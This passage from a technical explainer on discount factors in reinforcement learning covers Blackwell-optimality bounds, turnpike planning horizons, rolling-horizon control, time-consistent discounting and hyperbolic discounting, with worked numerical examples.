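The bound is still useful in theory. The number of digits needed to write η grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and some linear-programming methods have running times that depend on the number of digits rather than on the effective horizon. Grand-Clément and Petrik used this to obtain a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving one discounted problem. Value iteration would be impractically slow at this γ, because its guaranteed progress per iteration shrinks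 with 1 − γ.

### Sharper bounds for stochastic problems

Allamigeon and colleagues published much tighter bounds in October 2026. They only need to compare policies that differ in a single state, so their polynomials have degree at most |S| − 1 instead of 2|S| − 1. They also write the polynomials in terms of the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, which is 0 when γ is 1. They then need a lower bound on the positive roots, and a simple bound due to Cauchy works well.

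Let M be the common denominator of the transition probabilities, and scale the rewards to integers no larger than W in absolute value. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that the interest rate at the Blackwell discount factor satisfies

ρ_Bw ≥ 1 / (4 W M^(|S|−1) C),

where C is the largest binomial coefficient of order |S| + 1. For the two-state problem in tenths, M = 10, W = 10 and C = 3, so ρ_Bw is at least 1/1,200. Any γ above about 0.9992 is high enough. The required effective horizon falls from 2.4 × 10²² steps to about 1,200.

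They also construct problems that need a γ close to this limit. In one with two states, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or make an attempt, which gives a reward of −19 and succeeds one time in ten. After a success, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever. An attempt is worthwhile only if one tenth of the discounted value of these later rewards exceeds 19, that is, if γ/(1−γ) > 190. This gives γ_Bw = 190/191 ≈ 0.995, an effective horizon of 191 steps. The rewards range from −19 to 1, but adding 9 to each puts them between −10 and 10 without changing the best policy. For two-state problems of this precision, the worst-case effective horizon therefore lies between 191 and 1,201 steps.

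With more states, the agent needs |S| − 1 successes in a row, each with probability 1/M, and any failure sends it back to the start. The effective horizon at γ_Bw is then at least (2W−1)M^(|S|−1). For ten states and the same M and W, this is 19 billion steps, while the general bound gives about 18 trillion. Both bounds grow at the same rate with M, but they differ by a factor of roughly 2C. Allamigeon and colleagues leave that gap as an open problem.

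In these constructions, waiting has gain 0 and attempting has gain 1, so below γ_Bw the discounted-optimal policy is not even average-reward optimal. The high γ is needed to find the policy with the better long-run reward, not just to break ties between policies with equal gain.

### Deterministic problems

If every action leads to a single known state, M is 1 and the sequence of unlikely successes is impossible. The worst case then comes from rewards of opposite sign that nearly cancel. Suppose the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or take a loop back to the same state with integer rewards c₀, c₁, c₂, …. Taking the loop is worthwhile exactly when c₀ + c₁γ + c₂γ² + … is positive. The Blackwell discount factor is the largest root of this polynomial between 0 and 1, so the worst case depends on how close to 1 such a root can be when the coefficients are integers of limited size.

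For rewards of fixed size, Allamigeon and colleagues prove an upper bound on 1/ρ_Bw of order exp(c√|S| log |S|), where c is a constant. They also show that, for infinitely many values of |S|, some problems have 1/ρ_Bw greater than W exp(c′(|S| log |S|)^(1/3)), where c′ is another constant. The worst case in deterministic problems therefore grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states, but more slowly than the exponential growth possible in stochastic problems. The exact growth rate between these bounds is unknown.

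A γ high enough for average-reward optimality alone is much easier to guarantee. In a deterministic problem, a 1/ρ above 4W × C(|S| + 1, 3) is enough. With 100 states and W = 10, this threshold is about 6.7 million, and it grows only with the cube of the number of states.

These results describe the worst problem of a given size, and a particular task may need a much lower discount factor. Dewanto and Gallagher empirically estimated γ_Bw at about 0.83 in one grid-navigation task. The bounds also depend on how precisely the problem's numbers are specified. Without a limit on precision, no general bound exists, because a policy's advantage in gain can be arbitrarily small, and it then needs an arbitrarily long horizon to make up for lower early rewards. Estimating each probability from 1,000 observations rather than 10 raises M from 10 to 1,000 and makes the two-state bound 100 times larger,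 although the task is the same.

### Why a high enough γ may not be enough

The guarantee for discount factors above γ_Bw assumes exact solutions. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019), a preprint labeled as work in progress, considers a state where staying gives a small reward ε per step, while a state H steps away gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Staying is better only if ε > γ^H, so with ε = 0.01 and H = 100, leaving becomes optimal at γ ≈ 0.955.

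At γ = 0.96, leaving is worth 0.42 and staying is worth 0.25, a difference of 0.17. The best state is worth 25, so an algorithm that permits an error of 1 per cent of that maximum, or 0.25, may still choose to stay. It would then earn an average reward of 0.01 per step instead of 1. Denis concludes that a near-optimal policy may not even be average-reward optimal, however small the permitted error. In this example, raising γ to 0.99 helps because leaving is then worth 36.6 and staying 1, a difference of more than a third of the new maximum of 100.

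If policies differ only in bias or later terms, raising γ can shrink the relative difference between their values. The values of the two machine policies differ by 32 per cent of the larger value at γ = 0.9, but by only 0.4 per cent at γ = 0.999. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore recommend a γ above γ_Bw but not too close to 1, where the upper limit depends on the precision of the computation. Neither γ_Bw nor the upper limit is usually known in advance.

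### Is discounting an objective for continuing tasks?

In small problems, a single policy is optimal in every state. Such a policy may not exist when the agent uses function approximation, which computes actions or values from a limited set of parameters and can't treat every state separately. Suppose a robot can't tell two corridors apart and must turn the same way in both. Turning left is worth 5 in the first corridor and 1 in the second, while turning right is worth 2 and 4. Neither policy is better in both corridors, so ranking them requires a weight for each corridor. Left is better if the first corridor has more than half of the weight.

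In a continuing task, which has no end, one natural choice is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. Naik and colleagues, in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), argue that γ then has no effect on the ranking. Write d(s) for the long-run share of time that a policy spends in state s. Averaging the Bellman equation with these weights gives

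Σ d(s)V(s) = g + γ Σ d(s)V(s),

because the state one step later has the same long-run distribution. Hence

Σ d(s)V(s) = g/(1−γ).

The averaged discounted value ranks policies by gain alone for every γ below 1, not just for γ near 1, because it equals the gain times 1/(1−γ), a factor that is the same for all policies. Naik and colleagues conclude that discounting does not define a proper optimisation problem for continuing tasks with function approximation, and that researchers should maximise average reward instead.

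The identity is correct, but its weights differ from policy to policy. Suppose an agent in state X can stay, which earns 1 per step, or fetch, which earns 0 and leads to state Y. State Y pays 3 and leads back to X. At γ = 0.2, the values are:

| Policy | Value in X | Value in Y | Average over states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | **1.25** | **3.25** | 1.25 |
| Fetch | 0.625 | 3.125 | **1.875** |

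Staying is better from either state, yet fetching has the higher average value because it spends half its time in Y, where values are high, while staying spends no time there in the long run. The average for fetching therefore includes the benefit of being in Y but not the delay in getting there from X. If the same fixed weights on X and Y are used for both policies, staying is better at γ = 0.2 and fetching is better above γ = 0.5, whatever the weights, so γ does affect the ranking.

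Dewanto and Gallagher do not discuss Naik and colleagues' paper, but their analysis contains this reply. They derive the same identity and note that it is only approximate when the weights come from the states where the agent starts. Discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its value, use starting states in their objective, which is well defined and depends on γ. However, the best available policy can then depend on the starting states, as it does for the robot in the two corridors. In a task that runs for years, the first state may be an arbitrary basis for choosing a policy.

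A second reply concerns how algorithms find policies with a high gain. Dewanto and Gallagher give an exact formula for the gradient of the gain as a sum of two terms. The first uses discounted action values. The second is multiplied by 1−γ and depends on how a change in the policy alters the long-run state distribution. Because that change is hard to estimate, practitioners usually drop the second term. This introduces an error that shrinks as γ approaches 1, so γ affects which policy the algorithm finds even though the goal is average reward. The result supports using discounting as a method but does not answer Naik and colleagues' objection to it as a goal.

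Their argument is therefore strongest when the designer cares about long-run reward per step and has added γ for convenience. Dewanto and Gallagher also favour maximising average reward directly in recurrent problems. If γ represents an interest rate or a real risk that the process will end, rewards are worth less the later they arrive after the current state, and long-run visit frequencies are the wrong weights.

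### Total reward in episodic tasks

Average reward can't replace discounting in episodic tasks, because every policy that reaches the terminal state has a gain of 0. These policies have to be compared by their bias instead. Dewanto and Gallagher note that in such tasks, bias optimality is the same as maximising the total reward, provided that total is finite. If every policy eventually ends the episode, any γ above γ_Bw therefore gives a policy with the highest total reward.

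Dewanto and Gallagher also propose using average reward by replacing the terminal state with one that sends the agent back to the start. In two episodic environments, this version learned faster than one that maximised total reward, and both reached the same final performance. But the two objectives can favour different policies. Suppose one policy earns 10 in a ten-step episode and another earns 6 in a two-step episode, with one extra step for each reset. The first has the higher total, but averages only 10/11 ≈ 0.91 per step, compared with 6/3 = 2 for the second. This conflict can't arise in their grid task, because each move before the goal gives a reward of −1, so a shorter route improves both measures.

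Raising γ may also fail to align the discounted objective with total reward. In *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Yin and colleagues find that this can happen when the environment contains cycles, which let an agent return to the same states repeatedly.

A cycle can cause trouble when an agent's value estimates ignore a time limit. Suppose the agent must choose between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while the right branch leads into a loop that gives 0.01 per step and has no exit. The designer stops every episode after 50 steps and judges the agent by its total reward, so left yields 1 and right yields 0.5. If the agent computes its values as though the loop continued forever, it values the right branch at 0.01/(1−γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.99. An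 agent with γ = 0.98 therefore goes left and gets the higher total, but an agent with any γ above 0.99 goes right. Without the time limit, the loop's total reward would be infinite and going right would be correct.

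## Planning to a fixed horizon

In the loop example, the agent chose badly because its value estimates didn't account for the time limit. To account for a limit, an agent needs a separate value for each number of steps left. A planner can compute these values by working backwards from the end.

### Backward induction

Let V_h(s) be the highest expected return from state s with h steps left. With no steps left there is nothing more to collect, so V₀(s) = 0. For h = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

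V_h(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_{h−1}(s′)],

and the maximising action is the best one with h steps left. This method, backward induction, uses the same update as value iteration. H rounds of value iteration from a starting guess of zero therefore solve the H-step problem exactly.

Suppose that rewards are undiscounted and that the drone from the first section earns 5 per step with a full battery, which never runs down. With a low battery, staying earns 5, and the battery survives with probability ½. Recharging takes one step and earns 0.

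| Steps left | Value with full battery | Low battery: stay | Low battery: recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | **5** | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | **7.5** | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 8.75 | **10** |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | **15** |

The drone should stay when it has one or two steps left, because it has too little time to benefit from a full battery, and recharge when it has three or more. The optimal action depends on the time left as well as the battery, so the agent's state has to include both. Including the time left also matters when an agent learns under a time limit.

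Backward induction takes much less computation than checking every plan. In a problem with 10 states and two actions in each, there are 1,024 possible policies for each step, which makes about 10⁶⁰ plans over 20 steps. Backward induction evaluates the 20 state-action pairs once per step, for a total of 400 evaluations.

### A hard cut compared with a discount

In the two-branch example without discounting, the steady branch earns H over H steps and the delayed branch earns 2(H − 10) if H is at least 10, so the delayed branch is better only when more than 20 steps remain. With discounting and no time limit, the delayed branch is better when γ is above 0.933, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 15 steps.

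If, after a wait of n steps, the delayed branch gives a reward of R per step instead of 2, it has the higher return under a fixed horizon when H > nR/(R − 1). The two thresholds for a wait of 10 steps are as follows.

| Reward ratio R | Fixed horizon must exceed | Effective horizon must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 110 | 105.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 2.7 |

The thresholds nearly agree for small improvements but differ for large ones, because a fixed horizon gives no weight to rewards beyond it. A planner with H = 10 rejects the delayed branch however large its reward is. An agent with γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of the same length, but it accepts the delayed branch if R is above 2.87.

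### Truncation error

Planners often use a finite horizon for a task that has no deadline, because looking further ahead takes more computation. The rewards they leave out are then a source of error. By the truncation bound from the first section, the rewards after the first H steps contribute at most γ^H r_max/(1−γ). This limit applies to every policy, so it also applies to the difference between the optimal H-step value and the optimal infinite-horizon value. To keep the error to ε or less, the planner needs

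H ≥ ln[r_max/(ε(1−γ))] / ln(1/γ).

With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, a planner must plan 459 steps ahead to keep its value error to at most 1. About 1 per cent of the discount weight lies beyond that point. The same error bound requires 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and 6,905 at γ = 0.999. The required horizon grows faster than the effective horizon because a higher γ also increases the total value that a planner can miss.

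### The turnpike theorem

A planner can choose the right action long before its values are accurate. *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* (Shapiro, 1968) proved that in a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, the best first action of a long enough plan is also optimal for the infinite horizon. The name comes from a comparison with a long car journey, which stays on the motorway until near the destination.

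The proof in *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) relies on the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best. Let Δ be the smallest gap across all states, ignoring ties. Since there are finitely many states and actions, Δ is positive unless every action is optimal, in which case there is nothing to prove.

Write Q(s, a) for the infinite-horizon value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally, and Q_H(s, a) for the corresponding value over H steps. The two include the same immediate reward. If V_{H−1} is within e of the infinite-horizon value in every state, they therefore differ by at most γe. For an optimal action a* and a non-optimal action a,

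Q_H(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a*) − γe ≥ Q(s, a) + Δ − γe ≥ Q_H(s, a) + Δ − 2γe.

If γe is less than Δ/2, then a* is also better than a in the H-step problem. The error e shrinks to zero as H grows while Δ stays fixed, so this condition holds for all large enough H. By the truncation bound, any H with γ^H r_max/(1−γ) < Δ/2 is large enough.

The turnpike integer is the smallest N such that the same first action is optimal for every horizon of N or more steps. For the drone at γ = 0.9, N is 3. If its battery is low during a 100-step plan, the drone should recharge at any of the first 98 steps but stay at either of the last two.

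The words "or more" are necessary because a short plan can be optimal by accident. In the hazard fork at γ = 0.9, going left for an immediate 10 is optimal. A one-step plan also goes left, because it includes no reward on the right. A two-step plan includes the reward of 50 but not the loss that follows, so it values the right branch at 45 and goes right. A three-step plan includes the loss and goes left again, so the turnpike integer is 3.

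### The turnpike integer near a breakpoint

In the two-branch example with discounting, when H ≥ 10, the H-step value is (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) for the steady branch and 2(γ¹⁰ − γ^H)/(1 − γ) for the delayed branch. The delayed branch has the higher value when γ^H < 2γ¹⁰ − 1. This condition gives the turnpike integers in the last column.

| γ | Action gap | Horizon guaranteed by the gap argument | Turnpike integer |
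|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80.9 | 91 | 22 |
| 0.94 | 1.29 | 53 | 42 |
| 0.934 | 0.158 | 78 | 67 |
| 0.9331 | 0.011 | 115 | 105 |

The guarantees use a step that Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, call balancing. Here, it means subtracting 1 from every reward, which reduces r_max from 2 to 1 without changing any decision, because the values of all H-step plans fall by the same amount. Without balancing, the guarantee at γ = 0.99 would be 160 steps.

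Even the balanced guarantee gives a horizon four times as long as needed at γ = 0.99, because it allows for all the missing rewards favouring the steady branch. Both branches continue to give rewards after the cut, and only the difference between them matters. *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* makes the general point that finite-horizon policies converge at the rate of the relative values (the differences in value between states), not of the values themselves. In the extreme case where every action in every state leads to the same distribution of next states, the future is the same for every action, so one step of planning is enough.

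As γ falls towards the breakpoint at 0.933, the action gap goes to zero and the turnpike integer grows without limit. Each tenfold reduction in the distance to the breakpoint adds about 33 steps. At or below the breakpoint, the turnpike integer is 1 because the steady branch is better over every finite horizon.

Lewis and Paul's *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* identifies exactly which discount factors have this effect and calls them a "taboo set". Such discount factors exist in all but some exceptional problems. This matters to practitioners who estimate γ and then choose a planning horizon to match, because a small error in γ near one of these values can make the required horizon much longer.

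Feinberg and He give an even simpler case, where one action yields a reward of −1 and then 1 per step forever, and the other yields 1 and then −1 per step forever. The breakpoint is γ = ½. The turnpike integer is 1 for γ ≤ ½, but 6 at γ = 0.51, 9 at 0.501 and 13 at 0.5001.

They also show that the turnpike integer can grow without limit as γ approaches 1, even if the best policy never changes. In their example, one action gives rewards of 1 and 0 alternately forever, while the other gives 0.75 once and then 0.5 per step. The alternating rewards are worth more at every γ below 1, but only by 0.0013 at γ = 0.99. A plan with an even number of steps ends on a 0, which makes the alternating action look worse unless the plan is very long. The turnpike integer is 29 at γ = 0.9 and 527 at γ = 0.99.

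If the planner is slow to settle on the optimal actions, Feinberg and He suggest shifting γ slightly. They prove that between breakpoints, a small enough shift can't raise the turnpike integer and may lower it. In one of their examples, two actions tie in the three-step problem at exactly γ = ½, where the turnpike integer is 4. The integer drops to 3 at γ = 0.49 and γ = 0.51.

The remedy works well for isolated peaks like this one, but less well near a breakpoint. In the two-branch example, raising γ from 0.934 to 0.94 shortens the required horizon from 67 steps to 42. Lowering γ to 0.933 shortens the horizon to one step but makes the steady branch optimal. If the breakpoint's location is unknown, a planner can't determine which direction leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

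Stopping too early near a breakpoint often loses little value. At γ = 0.934, a planner with a horizon of fewer than 67 steps takes the steady branch and loses 0.158, about 1 per cent of the value available. Feinberg and He note that for any fixed tolerance, the number of rounds value iteration needs to find a nearly optimal policy has a bound that is continuous in γ. The required horizon is unbounded only when the planner must find an exactly optimal action. As with other near-ties, however, the loss can be much larger if the discount factor used for evaluation is higher than the one used for planning.

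### Ties

The theorem guarantees only that the first action is one of the infinite-horizon optimal actions. When there are several, planning to a finite horizon may consistently miss some of them. At the two-branch breakpoint, both branches have the same infinite-horizon value, but the steady branch has the higher value at every finite horizon because cutting off later rewards removes more from the delayed branch. Piunovskiy notes that for each long horizon, one or the other of two tied actions may not be an optimal first step.

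This causes no loss in the infinite-horizon problem, where an agent can switch freely among optimal actions, but it means a finite plan can't list all of them. An agent also can't substitute one for another near a deadline, because actions with equal infinite-horizon values can have different finite-horizon values.

### Problems without discounting

Without discounting, the update is no longer a contraction, and the best first action may never settle as the horizon grows. Suppose a machine can do a one-step job that pays 0.9, or a two-step job that pays 0 and then 2. Repeating the long job earns more in the long run, an average of 1 per step. But if the number of steps is odd, the best plan includes one short job, and without discounting it doesn't matter when the machine does it. Starting with the short job is therefore optimal for every odd horizon. An agent that replans over an odd horizon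 after each job, and chooses the short job each time, earns only 0.9 per step.

Discounting removes the problem in this case. At γ = 0.99, the best plan for an odd horizon puts the short job last, and the turnpike integer is 2.

Piunovskiy gives a condition under which an undiscounted version of the theorem holds. When the horizon grows by one step, the optimal value of state s increases by V_{h+1}(s) − V_h(s). If the span of these increases (the largest minus the smallest over all states) tends to zero, then from some horizon onward the best first actions always form an average-reward optimal policy. In the machine example, the increase is 0.9 in one state and 1.1 in the other, and the two swap at every step, so the span stays at 0.2 and the condition fails.

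The proof again compares an error with a gap. The best possible gain and the gain of the policy that uses the current first actions both lie between the smallest and largest increases. The policy's gain therefore falls short of the best by at most the span, which is the difference between those two increases. There are finitely many policies, so there is a smallest positive shortfall. Once the span is below that shortfall, the policy must have the highest gain.

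The condition holds if the highest gain is the same from every state and every average-reward optimal policy is aperiodic. A policy is aperiodic if its returns to a state aren't confined to multiples of some number of steps greater than one. Repeating the two-step job violates the aperiodicity requirement because the machine is ready for a new job only every second step.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the undiscounted two-branch example, an extra step adds 1 on the steady branch and 2 on the delayed branch, so the span never falls below 1. The first action is still correct for every horizon above 20.

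In Piunovskiy's counterexample, an agent moves down a line and collects a reward at each step until it passes zero. One action gives a reward of 2 and moves the agent two units. The other gives slightly more but has a small chance of moving it three units, and its average reward per unit of distance is lower. The second action is still strictly better at every odd position, however far from the end. Moving two units at a time from an odd position leaves one unit unused at the end, so the first three-unit move doesn't reduce the number of rewards.

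### Terminal values

A planner that stops after H steps and ignores later rewards gives every final state a value of zero. It can instead start backward induction from a terminal value U(s), an estimate of what the final state is worth. If U is exact, one step of planning is enough, because the calculation is then the Bellman equation. In the two-branch example at γ = 0.99, one step leads to a state worth 100 on the steady branch and 182.7 on the delayed branch. A one-step planner therefore compares 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 with 0 + 0.99 × 182.7 = 180.9 and takes the delayed branch.

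Each round of backward induction multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so if U is wrong by at most d in any state, the error after H rounds is at most γ^H d. The truncation bound is the case U = 0, where d can be as large as r_max/(1−γ).

More accurate terminal value estimates allow a shorter plan for the same error. At γ = 0.99, halving d shortens the plan by about 69 steps. With rewards up to 1, keeping the error to at most 1 takes 459 steps with terminal values of zero, 230 with estimates accurate to within 10, and 69 with estimates accurate to within 2. At γ = 0.9, halving d saves fewer than seven steps.

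The estimates can be much less accurate if the planner only needs to choose the right action. In the one-step comparison above, each terminal value can be wrong by up to 40 without changing the choice. An error that is the same in every state doesn't affect the choice, because it changes every plan's value by the same amount.

In an example by Feinberg and He, an agent can earn 1 per step by staying where it is, or take 2 once and then earn 0.5 per step forever. The two choices are equally good at the breakpoint, γ = ⅔, where the two states are worth 3 and 1.5. Terminal values of 1 and −0.5 are both too low by 2 at that γ, but their difference is correct. With these terminal values, even a one-step plan chooses correctly at every γ, so the turnpike integer doesn't grow near the breakpoint.

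### Replanning at every step

In rolling-horizon control, or receding-horizon control, an agent plans H steps ahead, takes only the first action, and then replans H steps ahead from the state it reaches. Because the end of the plan keeps moving away, the agent may abandon later parts of its earlier plans. At γ = 0.9, a drone that replans with H = 3 never reaches the final two steps, when staying would be best, so it always recharges a low battery, which is worth 45. With H = 2, it stays every time until the battery dies, which is worth only 9.09.

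To bound the loss, suppose the continuation values V_{H−1} are within e of the true optimal values. By the argument for the turnpike theorem, the action the agent takes is worth at most 2γe less than the best one. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, so the largest possible loss L satisfies L ≤ 2γe + γL. With terminal values accurate to within d, e is at most γ^(H−1)d, and therefore

L ≤ 2γ^H d/(1−γ).

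With terminal values of zero, this becomes 2γ^H r_max/(1−γ)². It has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ) compared with the truncation bound because the planning error can recur at every step. For rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 needs a horizon of 986 steps, while limiting the error in a single plan's value to 1 needs 459. *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes the choice of terminal value as critical even though the error shrinks exponentially with H. That decrease is slow when γ is close to 1.

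The bound covers the worst case and can be far above the actual loss. For the drone with H = 3 and γ = 0.9, it allows a loss of 729, although no state has a value above 50 and the actual loss is zero.

A planner can get a better guarantee by comparing its value estimates at successive horizons. According to *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020), the first actions of the H-step plans form a policy within ε of optimal once the span of V_H − V_{H−1} is at most ε(1−γ)/γ. For the drone at γ = 0.9, this test guarantees a loss of at most 1 after 38 steps, while the general bound requires 66. The test uses the span because adding the same amount to every state's value doesn't change which action is best.

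## Moving horizons and other ways of discounting

An agent that replans at every step, looking H steps ahead, has a horizon that moves forward with it. If γ is below 1, the rolling-horizon bounds show that the loss this can cause shrinks as H grows. Without discounting, a moving horizon of any length above one step can make an agent postpone a reward forever.

### Time consistency

An agent is time consistent if the plan it prefers today is still the one it prefers when the time comes to carry it out. A time-consistent agent can still react to new information, because a plan can specify a different action for each possible event. An inconsistent agent reaches a situation it had planned for and prefers a different action from the one it planned.

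Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, make this precise by letting the weights depend on the agent's current step. At step k, the agent gives the reward at step t a weight d(k, t). The weights are time consistent if, in every environment, the optimal policies computed at any two steps choose the same actions in all later situations.

A fixed deadline meets this definition. If rewards count up to step 100, a reward at step 60 has weight 1 whether the agent is at step 1 or step 50. A constant γ also meets it. The weight on step 60 rises as that step approaches, but step 61 always has γ times the weight of step 60, so their relative weights never change. A moving window of 10 steps does not meet it. At step 1 the agent ignores a reward at step 15, but from step 6 onward it gives that reward full weight, so a plan that was best at step 1 may no longer be best at step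 6.

### Waiting forever

In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a one-off reward that grows while it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. An agent that doesn't discount and has a two-step window compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. It then compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and because the next reward is always larger, it never collects anything. A ten-step window doesn't help, because the agent always plans to collect nine steps from now.

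An undiscounted agent with a fixed deadline of 100 steps waits until the last step and collects 100/101. An agent with γ = 0.9 and no deadline compares discounted payments:

| Waits | Payment | Value at the start, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3/4 | **0.6075** |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.583 |

The agent plans to wait twice and does so. At the third step, it collects 3/4, because waiting another step for 4/5 would be worth only 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72.

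The nth payment is n/(n+1), and collecting it is better than waiting once more when (n+1)² > 1/(1−γ). The agent therefore waits until n + 1 exceeds the square root of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.999, it collects 31/32 after 30 waits. The rule compares only the current payment with the next one, so an agent can apply it with a two-step window. At γ = 0.9, an agent collects 3/4 with either a two-step window or an infinite horizon. An agent waits forever only if its window moves and it does not discount.

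Many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth at each move, so they use a moving window. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because few games reward postponement in this way.

### Which weights are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter prove that weights are time consistent exactly when the weights used at each step k are a rescaled copy of the original ones:

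d(k, t) = αₖ d(1, t) for all t ≥ k,

where αₖ doesn't depend on t. Rescaling is harmless because it multiplies the value of every plan by the same number. To see that nothing else works, consider a choice between a reward at step 60 and another at step 61, with sizes chosen so that the agent is indifferent at step 1. If the ratio of the two weights later changes, the agent is no longer indifferent. A small change to one of the rewards then produces a case in which it strictly prefers one option at step 1 and the other option later.

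If the weight depends only on the delay n between now and the reward, it can be written as w(n). Moving forward one step shortens every delay by one, so consistency requires the ratio w(n+1)/w(n) to be a constant, γ. If an immediate reward has weight 1, then w(n) = γⁿ. Exponential discounting is therefore the only consistent form when weights depend only on delay. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) established the original result, and Lattimore and Hutter's theorem gives its counterpart for discrete steps.

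The theorem assumes finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and a remaining expected value that tends to zero over time under every policy. Weights with a finite sum satisfy the last condition. The theorem also requires consistency in every environment, so weights that fail this requirement may still be consistent in a particular task.

The result allows other shapes of discounting if the weights are tied to dates. An agent could weight the reward at step t by 1/t for its whole life and never change its plans. It becomes inconsistent when it restarts a non-exponential discount at every step. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) attributes the exponential's special status to its multiplicative property, by which the weight over five steps is the weight over two steps times the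 weight over three. Without that property, Bellman's principle of optimality fails, and an agent can't find its preferred plan by working backwards with a single value for each state.

Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, measured by the agent's original weights, in terms of how much the weights change from step to step, so rounding errors in γ can't cause anything like the endless waiting. This doesn't limit the loss for an undiscounted window, because each step forward adds a reward with full weight at the far end, and these changes add up without limit.

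### Planning around future choices

An agent that knows its preferences will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Each player chooses the action at one step to maximise the return under that step's discount weights. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a game always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no player gains by deviating alone.

The waiting example with a two-step window has exactly two equilibria. The agent prefers to wait if it knows that it will collect at the next step. If it knows that it will wait at the next step, waiting now would yield nothing within its window, so it collects now. An equilibrium policy must therefore alternate between collecting and waiting. It yields 1/2 at once if it starts by collecting, or 2/3 after one wait if it starts by waiting. The theory doesn't determine which of the two the agent should follow, and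 Lattimore and Hutter treat this ambiguity as another reason to use consistent weights.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward after a delay of t the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means less patience. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount this way. The weight falls steeply at first and then more gradually. With k = 0.2 per day, it drops by 17 per cent over the first day but by only 3 per cent between day 30 and day 31.

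This can reverse a preference. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 does the same:

| Days until the $100 | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | **15.3** |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | **100** | 91.7 |

The agent plans to wait for the larger sum but switches to the smaller one when fewer than five days remain. An exponential agent makes the same choice however many days remain, taking the $110 if its daily γ is above 0.909 and the $100 if γ is below that.

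Hyperbolic weights also have an infinite sum, so a reward of 1 per step forever has infinite value. Fedus and colleagues avoid this by considering only episodes that end.

### Hyperbolic weights from an unknown risk

A constant γ matches a known, constant risk that the process ends. If that risk, called the hazard rate, is λ per unit of time, the process survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), so γ = e^(−λ). Sozou (1998) showed in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* that uncertainty about λ leads to other forms of discounting.

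Suppose that λ is constant but unknown, and that the agent's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging the survival chance over these beliefs gives

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

which is exactly the hyperbolic weight. It falls more slowly at long delays because a process that survives for long probably had a low hazard rate from the start. Other beliefs give other shapes. If λ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and k, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

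This derivation explains how an agent compares different delays at a single moment, but it doesn't by itself justify a reversal. An agent that has survived for 30 days has evidence that the hazard rate is low. By Bayes' rule, its beliefs about λ still follow an exponential distribution, but the mean falls from 0.2 to 0.2/(1 + 0.2 × 30) ≈ 0.029. The $110 tomorrow is then worth about $106.90, so the agent still prefers it to $100 today. Its updated weights are the original weights, rescaled, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires. The preference reverses only if the agent returns to k = 0.2 every day, either because it ignores its own survival or because each day brings a new, unknown risk.

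### Learning hyperbolic values

Standard algorithms learn values through the Bellman equation, which needs a constant ratio between successive weights. In 2019, Fedus and colleagues got around this by writing the hyperbolic weight as an average of exponential ones. For k = 1,

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t),

and other values of k need only an extra factor that weights some γ more than others. For a fixed policy, the hyperbolic value is therefore a weighted average of ordinary discounted values. Their agent learned values for a finite set of discount factors at the same time, using a shared neural network, and added them up with the appropriate weights.

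They first tested the method in Pathworld, where an agent makes one choice among several paths. Path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. The agent trained without risk but was evaluated under an unknown hazard rate drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. With the matching k, its value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for the single discount factors they tried.

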